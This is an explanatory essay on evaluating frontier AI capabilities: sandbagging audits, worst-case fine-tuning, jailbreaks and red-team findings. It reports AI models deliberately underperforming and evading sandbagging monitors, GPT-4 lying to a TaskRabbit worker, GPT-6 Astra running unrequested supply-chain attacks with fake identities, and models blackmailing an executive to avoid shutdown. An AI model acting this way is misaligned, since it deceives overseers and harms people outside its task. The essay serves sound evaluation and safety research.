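Steering may also have to suit the kind of lock. The direction that worked on models locked by fine-tuning didn't work on models prompted to underperform. It also failed on models with a more elaborate lock called circuit-breaking, which left them unable to produce coherent text even after steering. An auditor who doesn't know why a model is underperforming therefore can't be sure that a steering method tested on one kind of lock will work.

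### Looking for sandbaggers among honest models

The researchers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but an auditor has to find that out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that tested whether auditors could. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. Two of the three honest models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers and could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which the team knew was honest.

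The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without permission to train the models. They classified only Oak correctly, suspected all three honest models, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With 80 more hours and permission to train, they correctly flagged Cedar and cleared one honest model but reversed their correct verdict on Oak, so they ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

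The table summarises how the main methods performed, including some that the researchers tested or extended after the contest.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Nothing suspicious about Cedar, and many false alarms about honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Similar gains for honest models and sandbaggers |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in the activations | Correct warnings about Cedar, no help with Oak, and false alarms caused by harmless habits |
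| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Full performance restored in both sandbaggers, and gains in some honest models |
| Training on one correct answer from a different test | Large gains for Cedar and almost none for Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gains for any model |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains, with or without sandbagging |

The auditors' expectations helped mislead them about an honest model called Yew. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model they trusted, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The auditors put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a bigger model to do better. The contest rules rewarded confident answers, so 95% may overstate their confidence.

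Asking a model directly is no more dependable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model that Taylor and colleagues used to make Cedar and Oak, gave false confessions on three questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of gpt-oss gave none.

### Why training raises false alarms

Training on one correct answer was the most useful method in the contest. For each test, the auditors took a transcript in which Claude Opus 4 solved a problem, trained the audited model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest score. This raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password. The method would also have exposed Oak, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on the hacking exercises.

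Honest models, which weren't hiding anything, also improved. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Their ordinary scores had understated what they could do. Keeping the best of several versions probably inflated the gains too, just as the best-scoring of fifty equally good prompts looks better than it is.

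Suppose one model in twenty sandbags, and training on one example produces a large gain in 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models. Among 1,000 models, about 48 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would show a large gain. Only a fifth of the flagged models would be sandbagging, even though the test caught nearly every sandbagger.

False alarms of this kind don't matter if the aim is to measure capability, because either kind of model can score higher than it first did. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks they are testing, without first trying to find out which models are sandbagging. This doesn't always work, because open-ended research may have no correct answer to train on, and a reasoning model may get worse when it learns to imitate another model's way of thinking. Developers still have reasons to detect sandbagging, since a model that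 hides its abilities is a different problem from one that needed a better prompt.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

A single example raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Removing the lock can't account for the other 22 or so points. Either the example brought out a skill that the password had not, or Oak learned something from the example.

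Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses after training on one game, and Taylor and colleagues could see that the models had learned to do this from that game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves it had seen and get the same result. A player who moves first makes at most five moves, and against a fixed opponent there are only 945 ways to choose them, so fewer than ten bits are enough to specify the sequence a model has to learn.

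The number of training examples is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the model already had the skill. One example was enough to teach a fixed sequence of moves, while bringing out knowledge the model already had took hundreds on MMLU. Comparing accuracy before and after training doesn't settle the question either, because a model that hides a skill and a model that lacks it can have matching scores at both points.

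Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model takes in along the way. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising the correct answer was to it. If the model gave that answer probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. The tester also measures the finished model's average surprise on new questions, *L*. The information absorbed over *n* examples, which the paper calls excess description length, is

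(*s*₁ − *L*) + (*s*₂ − *L*) + … + (*s*ₙ − *L*),

where *s*₁ is the surprise at the first example, *s*₂ at the second, and so on.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a surprise of 2 bits per question. Both train on 1,000 questions and finish with an average surprise of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to an 87% probability on the right answer. The first model's surprise is 2 bits on the first question, 1 bit on the second and 0.2 bits on all the rest, so it has absorbed 1.8 + 0.8, or 2.6 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily over the whole run, so it has absorbed about 900 bits. A few bits can't contain a chemistry course, so the first model must have already known the material, while the second was probably learning it.

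This is a better measure than a count of examples because it accounts for a long program containing more information than a letter. It also ignores pure memorisation. Donoway and colleagues show that the measure stays near zero when the answers are random, since the model can memorise them but gets no better on new questions.

But absorbing only a little information doesn't always mean that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can teach a model a lot when the underlying rule is simple, as with the noughts and crosses moves. Learning the answer format also produces an early drop in surprise that is unrelated to the skill. The result also depends on the training method, and a badly chosen method can make a hidden skill look new. Most of their paper is theory and invented examples, and it gives no threshold for deciding whether a real model already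 had a skill.

### Evidence from untrained tasks and comparison models

Training a model on mathematics can't teach it history, so its performance on tasks outside the training is often more informative than its performance on the trained tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on one group of subjects and found that performance also recovered in other groups, even when each group had its own password. In the auditing contest, one science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. That question can't have taught Cedar so much about hacking, so Cedar must already have had most of the skill.

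Training on one test can raise a model's score on another even if the model wasn't sandbagging. Training the honest Llama 3.1 8B on a coding example raised its score on reasoning problems by 10 points, as much as training it on a reasoning problem did. A model may also be hiding a skill even if training on other tests doesn't raise its score. Oak hid only its hacking skill, and only training on hacking revealed it. Examples from other tests left Oak's hacking score unchanged, which helped persuade the auditors, wrongly, that Oak was honest.

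Another sign of hidden capability is that a model outperforms its teacher. The locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B, so they must have drawn on ability of their own. As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the weak model that the lock had taught them to imitate, and performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain much of the improvement from good demonstrations, but it suggests that the locks were a little fragile and that almost any further training could loosen them.

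Testers can also compare how quickly the suspect model learns a skill with how quickly a model known to lack that skill learns it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models until they could no longer continue stories that had a twist. When retrained on such stories, these models needed far fewer examples than a control model and ended up performing better, because the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

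The comparison requires a control model that has never learned the skill in question, such as virology, but is equally capable in every other respect. Jain and colleagues worked with small models whose training they controlled, but nobody has such a control for a leading commercial model. An older or smaller model might learn more slowly simply because it is weaker, which would make the suspect model's normal learning look like the return of a hidden skill.

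Some researchers test for hidden capability without any training. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. They found a direction in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model that corresponded to step-by-step reasoning, and added it to the activations of a smaller, related model. The smaller model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. The added direction was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. But a capability that counts as absent today could turn out to have been latent if somebody finds a better way to steer the model.

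### How far artificial locks resemble natural hiding

Most of the evidence that a few examples are enough to unlock a hidden capability comes from models that researchers locked by fine-tuning, and such locks may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. They locked some by fine-tuning after normal training and trained others from the start to hide half of the functions. The models trained from the start to hide functions needed two to four times as many examples, but that number was still small, and all of them unlocked.

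Greenblatt and colleagues had also just trained most of their password-locked models to do the task well, and the password still triggered that behaviour. A capability that a model picked up from scattered pages in its training data and has never used may be harder to elicit. The locks follow one simple rule, whereas a natural failure might depend on the user, the topic and the wording together.

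Taylor and colleagues note that their models underperformed automatically, without needing to think about it. A model that sandbags deliberately would have to work out when and how to underperform, and it might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also recognise training meant to bring out its capability, perform well during that training, and go on underperforming elsewhere. Both of the study's final sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and ten models in all are too few to estimate how often any method would work.

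Le and colleagues offer some evidence from a less artificial case. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to do badly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without any fixed password. It scored 85% on ordinary questions and 4% on questions that looked like a test. Setting its activations to their honest values recovered 99% of the difference, so the simple switch isn't unique to passwords. But they trained this behaviour into the model on purpose, and it is unclear whether sandbagging that arose by itself would have such a switch.

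Password-locked models are most useful for finding weaknesses in an elicitation method. If a method can't recover a capability that researchers hid themselves, testers shouldn't rely on it to find one that nobody knows about. If the method succeeds, testers have learned that it works on one fairly easy kind of hiding.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, so the developer has to consider what an attacker could train it to do. It matters little whether that training would reveal a dangerous skill or teach one, except that revealing it would take fewer resources. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out such an attack on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and reported the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and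 millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it.

OpenAI researchers began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general benchmarks did not drop. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols that contained deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

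Wallace and colleagues compared the result mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also tested three open models from other developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts. Much of this gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so it is weak evidence of new biological skill. Even after targeted practice, the fine-tuned model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about level with o3 on a set of tests by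 SecureBio, an outside nonprofit.

Training on hacking challenges produced a gain on professional-level challenges that was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues found that it mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Other methods, including training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once.

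According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability level in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. OpenAI then released the gpt-oss weights.

The case that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had is fairly strong. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other open models, which would probably have improved too, so the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The claim that no attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High level is harder to support, because any weakness in the fine-tuning makes the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues list several such weaknesses. Their data sets were small, their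 harnesses were simple, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They did find that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a similar model whose training data hadn't been filtered in the same way, which suggests that restoring the material would bring no quick gains.

The hacking failures also leave some doubt, because a better harness might help a model that manages its time badly. Published weights stay available while harnesses and training methods improve, so the result describes only what a well-funded attacker could probably have done in 2025. Developers could strengthen such a result by running the same training on a password-locked copy of the model. If the training restored the locked skill, its failure to bring out other skills would be better evidence that the model lacked them.

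## Red-team tests and tests without safeguards

A refusal provides almost no evidence about capability, because a model asked how to grow a dangerous virus could refuse in the same words whether or not it knew the answer. Benchmarks usually still mark refusals as wrong answers, which is why the released gpt-oss scored about zero on one set of questions about biological threats.

Leaving the refusals out of the score only partly solves the problem. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. It scores 32% on the whole test and 80% on the questions it attempted. But those were probably the milder questions, so the 80% doesn't show how the model would do on the other 60. To find out, the tester has to get the model to answer them.

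### Three ways past a refusal

Testers can use a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, or switch off the filters around the ordinary model. They can also use a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards.

| Method | What the tester changes | What the result mainly measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | The weights | Capability | Outsiders need the developer to supply it |
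| Filters switched off | The software around the model | What the released weights do when nothing blocks them | The model may still refuse |
| Jailbreak | The prompt | How well the safeguards hold | The answers may be worse than the model's best |

A helpful-only model gives the best evidence that a skill is missing, because if it tries a task and fails, refusal can't be the reason. Its extra training may have changed its skills slightly, so a careful tester also compares it with the released model on harmless tasks.

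Switching off a model's filters doesn't change its weights. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's models, the filters that detect hacking, to measure underlying capability. AISI also disabled them in December 2026 for tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built without a deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished. AISI described the results as a minimum for what the models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router made the starting position easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected services directly. Even so, the runs are strong evidence that the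 underlying models can carry out a long attack on a network of this kind, though they don't show whether a customer could get the public version to do it.

A jailbreak test comes closer to answering that question, but it may cover only some of the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports jailbreak results for the model without its production filters, so they measure only the refusal training. In one of these tests, automated attackers get several attempts at each harmful request, and the model passes only if none of the attempts gets unsafe help. The model's failure rate is therefore the attackers' pass@*k*. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt, it would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

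### What a jailbreak does to the answers

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a good answer. On dangerous subjects, the quality of the answer is hard to judge, because few people have the expertise and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and harder problems from mathematics competitions.

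The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse one of these subjects, either through a standing instruction that the jailbreaks couldn't alter or through fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects without changing the calculations, and Haiku refused most of them. The odd wording might have made the problems harder, so they kept only those Haiku could solve in an equally odd but harmless version.

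They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured the accuracy of the answers. If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is

(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

Refusals don't count towards *J*, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The largest tax was 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. In one set of tests, the worst jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, the model's original accuracy was 44.5%, and the same jailbreak cut this by more than 80%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even though some of the jailbreaks got an answer from it more than 99% of the time.

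Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. When the researchers simply told the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, accuracy stayed at its original level, so the jailbreaks caused the losses, not the refusal training. How often a jailbreak got an answer didn't predict how good the answers were, and the largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

A tester who saw only the 8% would think this Llama model could barely do school mathematics. On a dangerous subject, the tester might make the same mistake and have no figure like the 93.9% to reveal it. A weak answer from a jailbroken model is therefore poor evidence of inability, and a tester who has to rely on jailbreaks should try several kinds. Treating every answer as dangerous help is the opposite mistake, because a jailbroken model may give fluent, detailed instructions that are wrong. Counting how often a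 jailbreak works therefore measures the safeguards, not the model's skill.

The Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, so these losses may differ in size in current models. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models, so that researchers could run the same comparison on truly harmful tasks.

### What a red-team finding can support

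Red-team findings can support four claims, each of which needs different evidence. One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something, as long as the testers didn't do the hard part themselves. To show that the model does it unprompted, the testers need runs in which nobody asked for or suggested the behaviour. A claim about ordinary use requires a rate measured on a fair sample of ordinary tasks. A claim that the public product allows the behaviour requires a test with the safeguards on.

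Retellings often replace one of these claims with another. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes one exercise in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the researchers had GPT-4 reason out loud, it wrote that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

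The system card leaves out much of what the researchers did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed ARC's own description of the test in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). GPT-4 couldn't operate a browser, so a researcher operated one for it. The researchers also suggested using TaskRabbit and provided an account. GPT-4 wrote the messages and came up with the lie.

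Vice's headline said that GPT-4 had hired the worker by pretending to be a vision-impaired human, and Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) tells the story as if the model had gone to the website by itself. These versions make the exercise look like evidence that GPT-4 could carry out such a plan alone. But according to the system card, ARC found overall that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources autonomously.

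The exercise is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to suit the situation. It is also some evidence that GPT-4 would lie without being told to, though an honest answer might have ended the task the researchers had given it. It is no evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone or could have used the website on its own. To test those abilities, ARC would have had to repeat the exercise without the suggestion and with a working browser tool.

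### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved much less help. AISI gave the model, with the cyber classifiers off, difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The exercises were entirely simulated, and other language models produced the response to every action Astra took.

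Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to attack anything outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

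The difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be luck. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, two models with the same underlying rate would show a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

The result is strong evidence that Astra can plan such an attack, but weaker evidence that it can carry one out. Astra thought of the attack, wrote the code and kept up the deception over many steps, whereas GPT-4 had needed people to suggest the plan and operate the browser. But a language model played the developers who accepted the code, and it may have been easier to fool than a person. AISI reports that when an agent tried something similar on the live internet during an earlier AISI test, a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it.

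The claim that Astra attacks unprompted is well supported, but only for situations like this one. AISI based the scenario on incidents involving other models, so it was looking for this behaviour where it was most likely to appear. Astra often asked for permission first (in 81% of cases, according to OpenAI), and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. OpenAI says that Astra sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising them as automated. A human supervisor who said no might have stopped many of these attacks.

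The wording of the instructions mattered even more. The system card reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's own report, published later that month, gives a rate of 29.2%, more than twice the 12%, so no single figure describes how often Astra does this.

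These figures don't measure how often Astra attacks in ordinary use, but OpenAI has better evidence from a simulation based on its employees' work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models, had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, and used an AI monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or getting around security controls, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

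The ranking is the reverse of AISI's. Sol also did worse when OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Astra never attacked the target. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted targets like these, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. That training may not have carried over to AISI's scenario. Which model is more likely to overstep therefore depends on the situation.

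AISI's result also can't show that the public product allows these attacks, because AISI switched off the classifiers and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. Other tests include protections that customers have. In one, the security company Gray Swan used a version of Astra with safeguards on and hid hostile instructions in material that the model had to read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of tasks when it ran without instructions about when to ask for approval, and in 8.0% with the instructions that users get by default. The 8.0% figure is the better guide to what a customer would encounter, while the 18.8% figure describes the model's tendencies in that test.

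### Blackmail in a fictional company

Testers who stage a scenario choose the model's goal, what it knows and which options it has. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario left the models few other options and placed the important facts unnaturally close together. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

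This demonstrates a modest capability. The model has to notice two facts in an inbox, connect them and write a threatening message. Few people doubted that it could do this, but it was surprising that it did so without being asked.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at AISI, compare research of this kind to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers drew large conclusions from memorable episodes. They argue that studies of AI scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions and clear hypotheses, and attribute beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence.

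One defence of these tests is that a single case is enough to show that a model can do something. If someone claims that a model would never blackmail anyone, one unrequested threat refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. This is correct, and it can matter a great deal for severe harms, which need attention even if testers had to search for the conditions that produce them.

But one case can't establish the larger conclusion many readers draw, that models will blackmail people to avoid replacement, because that is a claim about causes. The model may have been continuing a story that the emails seemed to set up, in which a character with a motive uses another character's secret against them. A tester could check by keeping the affair in the emails and removing the shutdown, or by keeping both and adding an easy, legitimate way to object. If the threats continued without the shutdown,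 avoiding replacement couldn't explain them.

Anthropic ran some controls of this kind. In a related scenario, where models could leak confidential documents to a competitor, most stopped leaking them when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal. The criticism that such studies lack controls therefore applies only partly to this one. The 96% comes from many runs, so it is more than an anecdote, but those runs repeat nearly the same scenario and give little information about other situations. In AISI's test of Astra, changing the instructions cut the rate by a factor of thirty.

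### Models that recognise a test

A staged scenario is less informative if the model realises it is staged. In one version of its blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that recognising a test greatly affects behaviour, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed, so something else about a run could have affected both the stated belief and the decision.

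A controlled experiment has to keep the task the same and change only how much it looks like a test. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. They gave it the same problems in the style of an exam and of an everyday request, with its reasoning effort set to medium or high. In the main mathematics experiment, with 50 runs per condition, the exam style made the model's working about 300 to 360 characters longer. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at medium effort and by 12 at high effort. The larger gain is six runs out of 50 and could easily be chance.

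The results for repairing short programs were similar, with 19 items per condition. At high effort, the exam style raised the share of answers in the required format by 26 percentage points, but the share of repairs that passed a content check didn't change. When the exam-style heading was in Urdu, accuracy on mathematics rose by 8 points at medium effort and fell by 12.5 at high effort. With 24 runs per condition, those changes amount to about two answers and three answers, respectively.

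These results fit the view that a test-like prompt changes a model's style much more than its ability. They are weak evidence about whether the model recognised a test, though, because the exam-style prompts also asked for step-by-step working, while the everyday prompts asked for only the answer. The model may have written more because the prompt told it to, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure recognition. A cleaner experiment would ask for the same kind of answer in both versions and vary only the signs of a test, such as a mention of grading.

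Another of their experiments kept the task more nearly constant. They praised the model either for caution or for confident, concise answers, and then gave it the same mathematics problems. At medium effort, accuracy was the same under both kinds of praise. At high effort, the model got 19 of 24 right with four confident wrong answers when praised for caution, and 16 of 24 right with eight confident wrong answers when praised for confidence. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the model seems to have changed how willing it was to express doubt.

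Newer models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often recognised the tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

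OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding work was less obviously a test. In 9.6% of those runs, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, against 53% fewer in the full set. Test recognition, at least of the kind the models expressed, is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better behaviour in that simulation.

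A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what that reasoning contains. OpenAI instructed models to reason in particular ways, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to sandbag, Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. These results don't show that Astra hides its suspicions without being told to, but they give testers less reason to assume that a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't recognised it.

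### What recognition changes

Recognising a test can improve a model's performance by leading it to reason for longer or check its work, much as a larger reasoning budget would, but it doesn't add knowledge or skill that the model's weights lack. A tester can limit this effect by fixing the budget, or measure it by comparing results across several budgets. A model that recognises a test can also perform worse if it chooses to do badly.

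A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly affects what it chooses to do, so it affects inferences about capability and propensity differently. If a model realises that a network is a simulation and breaks into it anyway, it has still shown that it can break into networks of that kind, because it had to find the weakness and write the code. But the break-in is weaker evidence that the model would attack a real company. Similarly, good behaviour by a model that recognises the test is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. A failure on a test of a dangerous skill is also harder to interpret, because the model may have failed deliberately.

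This matters for AISI's result because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the 29.2% is weak evidence of how it would behave on the open internet. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card. The card also notes that, in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before taking unauthorised action. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated can therefore still do real damage if it is mistaken.

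## From test results to claims about real use

A developer that tests a model for dangerous skills wants to know how much harm the model could do after release. Since the test mustn't cause that harm, the developer has to infer the answer from something safer. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, breaks this inference into four steps:

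1. Name the risk and choose a way to measure it.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the best performance the model can give on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to a limit on the original risk.

In one of the essay's examples, a model that its developer doesn't trust writes software. The risk is measured as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) the model could insert over the whole deployment. As a proxy task, researchers give the model programming problems and have it try to insert backdoors while a monitoring system is running. A red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers then make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors the model could insert in real use.

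A mistake at any step can spoil the conclusion. If the researchers count backdoors but the model could do more damage by leaking passwords, they have measured the wrong risk. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to overlook some threats, partly because models learn from different material than people do.

The right proxy task depends on the claim. Testers who want to show that a model can't do something need a task that any model capable of the real task would pass, while showing that it can requires a task that only such a model would pass. For example, finding a fault in a file that the tester has singled out is easier than finding one in a large computer system. Failure at the easier task is good evidence that the model can't do the harder one, but success is only weak evidence that it can.

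The third step fails when a poor harness, a small budget or a refusal keeps the score below the model's capability. Extrapolation can fail even after good elicitation, because real use is much larger and more varied than any test. A test with no successes in 300 attempts puts the success rate below about 1%, but a 1% rate would still produce 10,000 successes in a million uses.

### Attackers and unfamiliar inputs

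After a model is released, someone may get more out of it than its testers did. Redwood Research calls work meant to limit how much more "human-bounding elicitation". A red team stands in for the attackers, and the limit holds only if the team is at least as good as they are. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors representing terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people than all such terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. It can also use any new technique that the terrorists could read about.

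Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs at eliciting a model's capabilities but may not match a state with specialists and a large budget. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. But they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights, so anyone who relies on them also has to show that the weights are secure.

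Even without an attacker, a model may do something in use that it never did in a test, because something in the new inputs triggers the behavior. Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for attempts to put an upper bound on this risk. Testers need a stand-in for the model itself, such as a copy they have trained to do the dangerous task as well as it can, and they assume that the real model will do no more damage than the copy.

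This assumption can fail if the training misses the relevant behaviour. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, randomly choose five for training the model, and test it on the other five. One of the test tasks is to cooperate secretly with another AI, and the model does it badly. If the model was hiding only that skill, training on the first five tasks may not have brought it out. With so few tasks, splitting them at random does little to prevent this.

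People can misuse only the abilities they can bring out in a model. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester has found, so Barnett and Thiergart consider the risk from autonomous action much harder to assess than the risk from misuse.

### The argument that a model can't do something

An inability argument claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses an argument of this kind to illustrate what developers might say about current systems. The evidence is usually a failed test, and getting from there to the conclusion takes four premises:

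1. The proxy task is easier than the real one, so a model that could do the real task would have passed.
2. The testers elicited at least as much from the model as an adversary could.
3. Nothing else made the model underperform, such as sandbagging or a reluctance to do harm.
4. A safety margin separates the model's score from the dangerous level, wide enough to cover errors and methods that people invent later.

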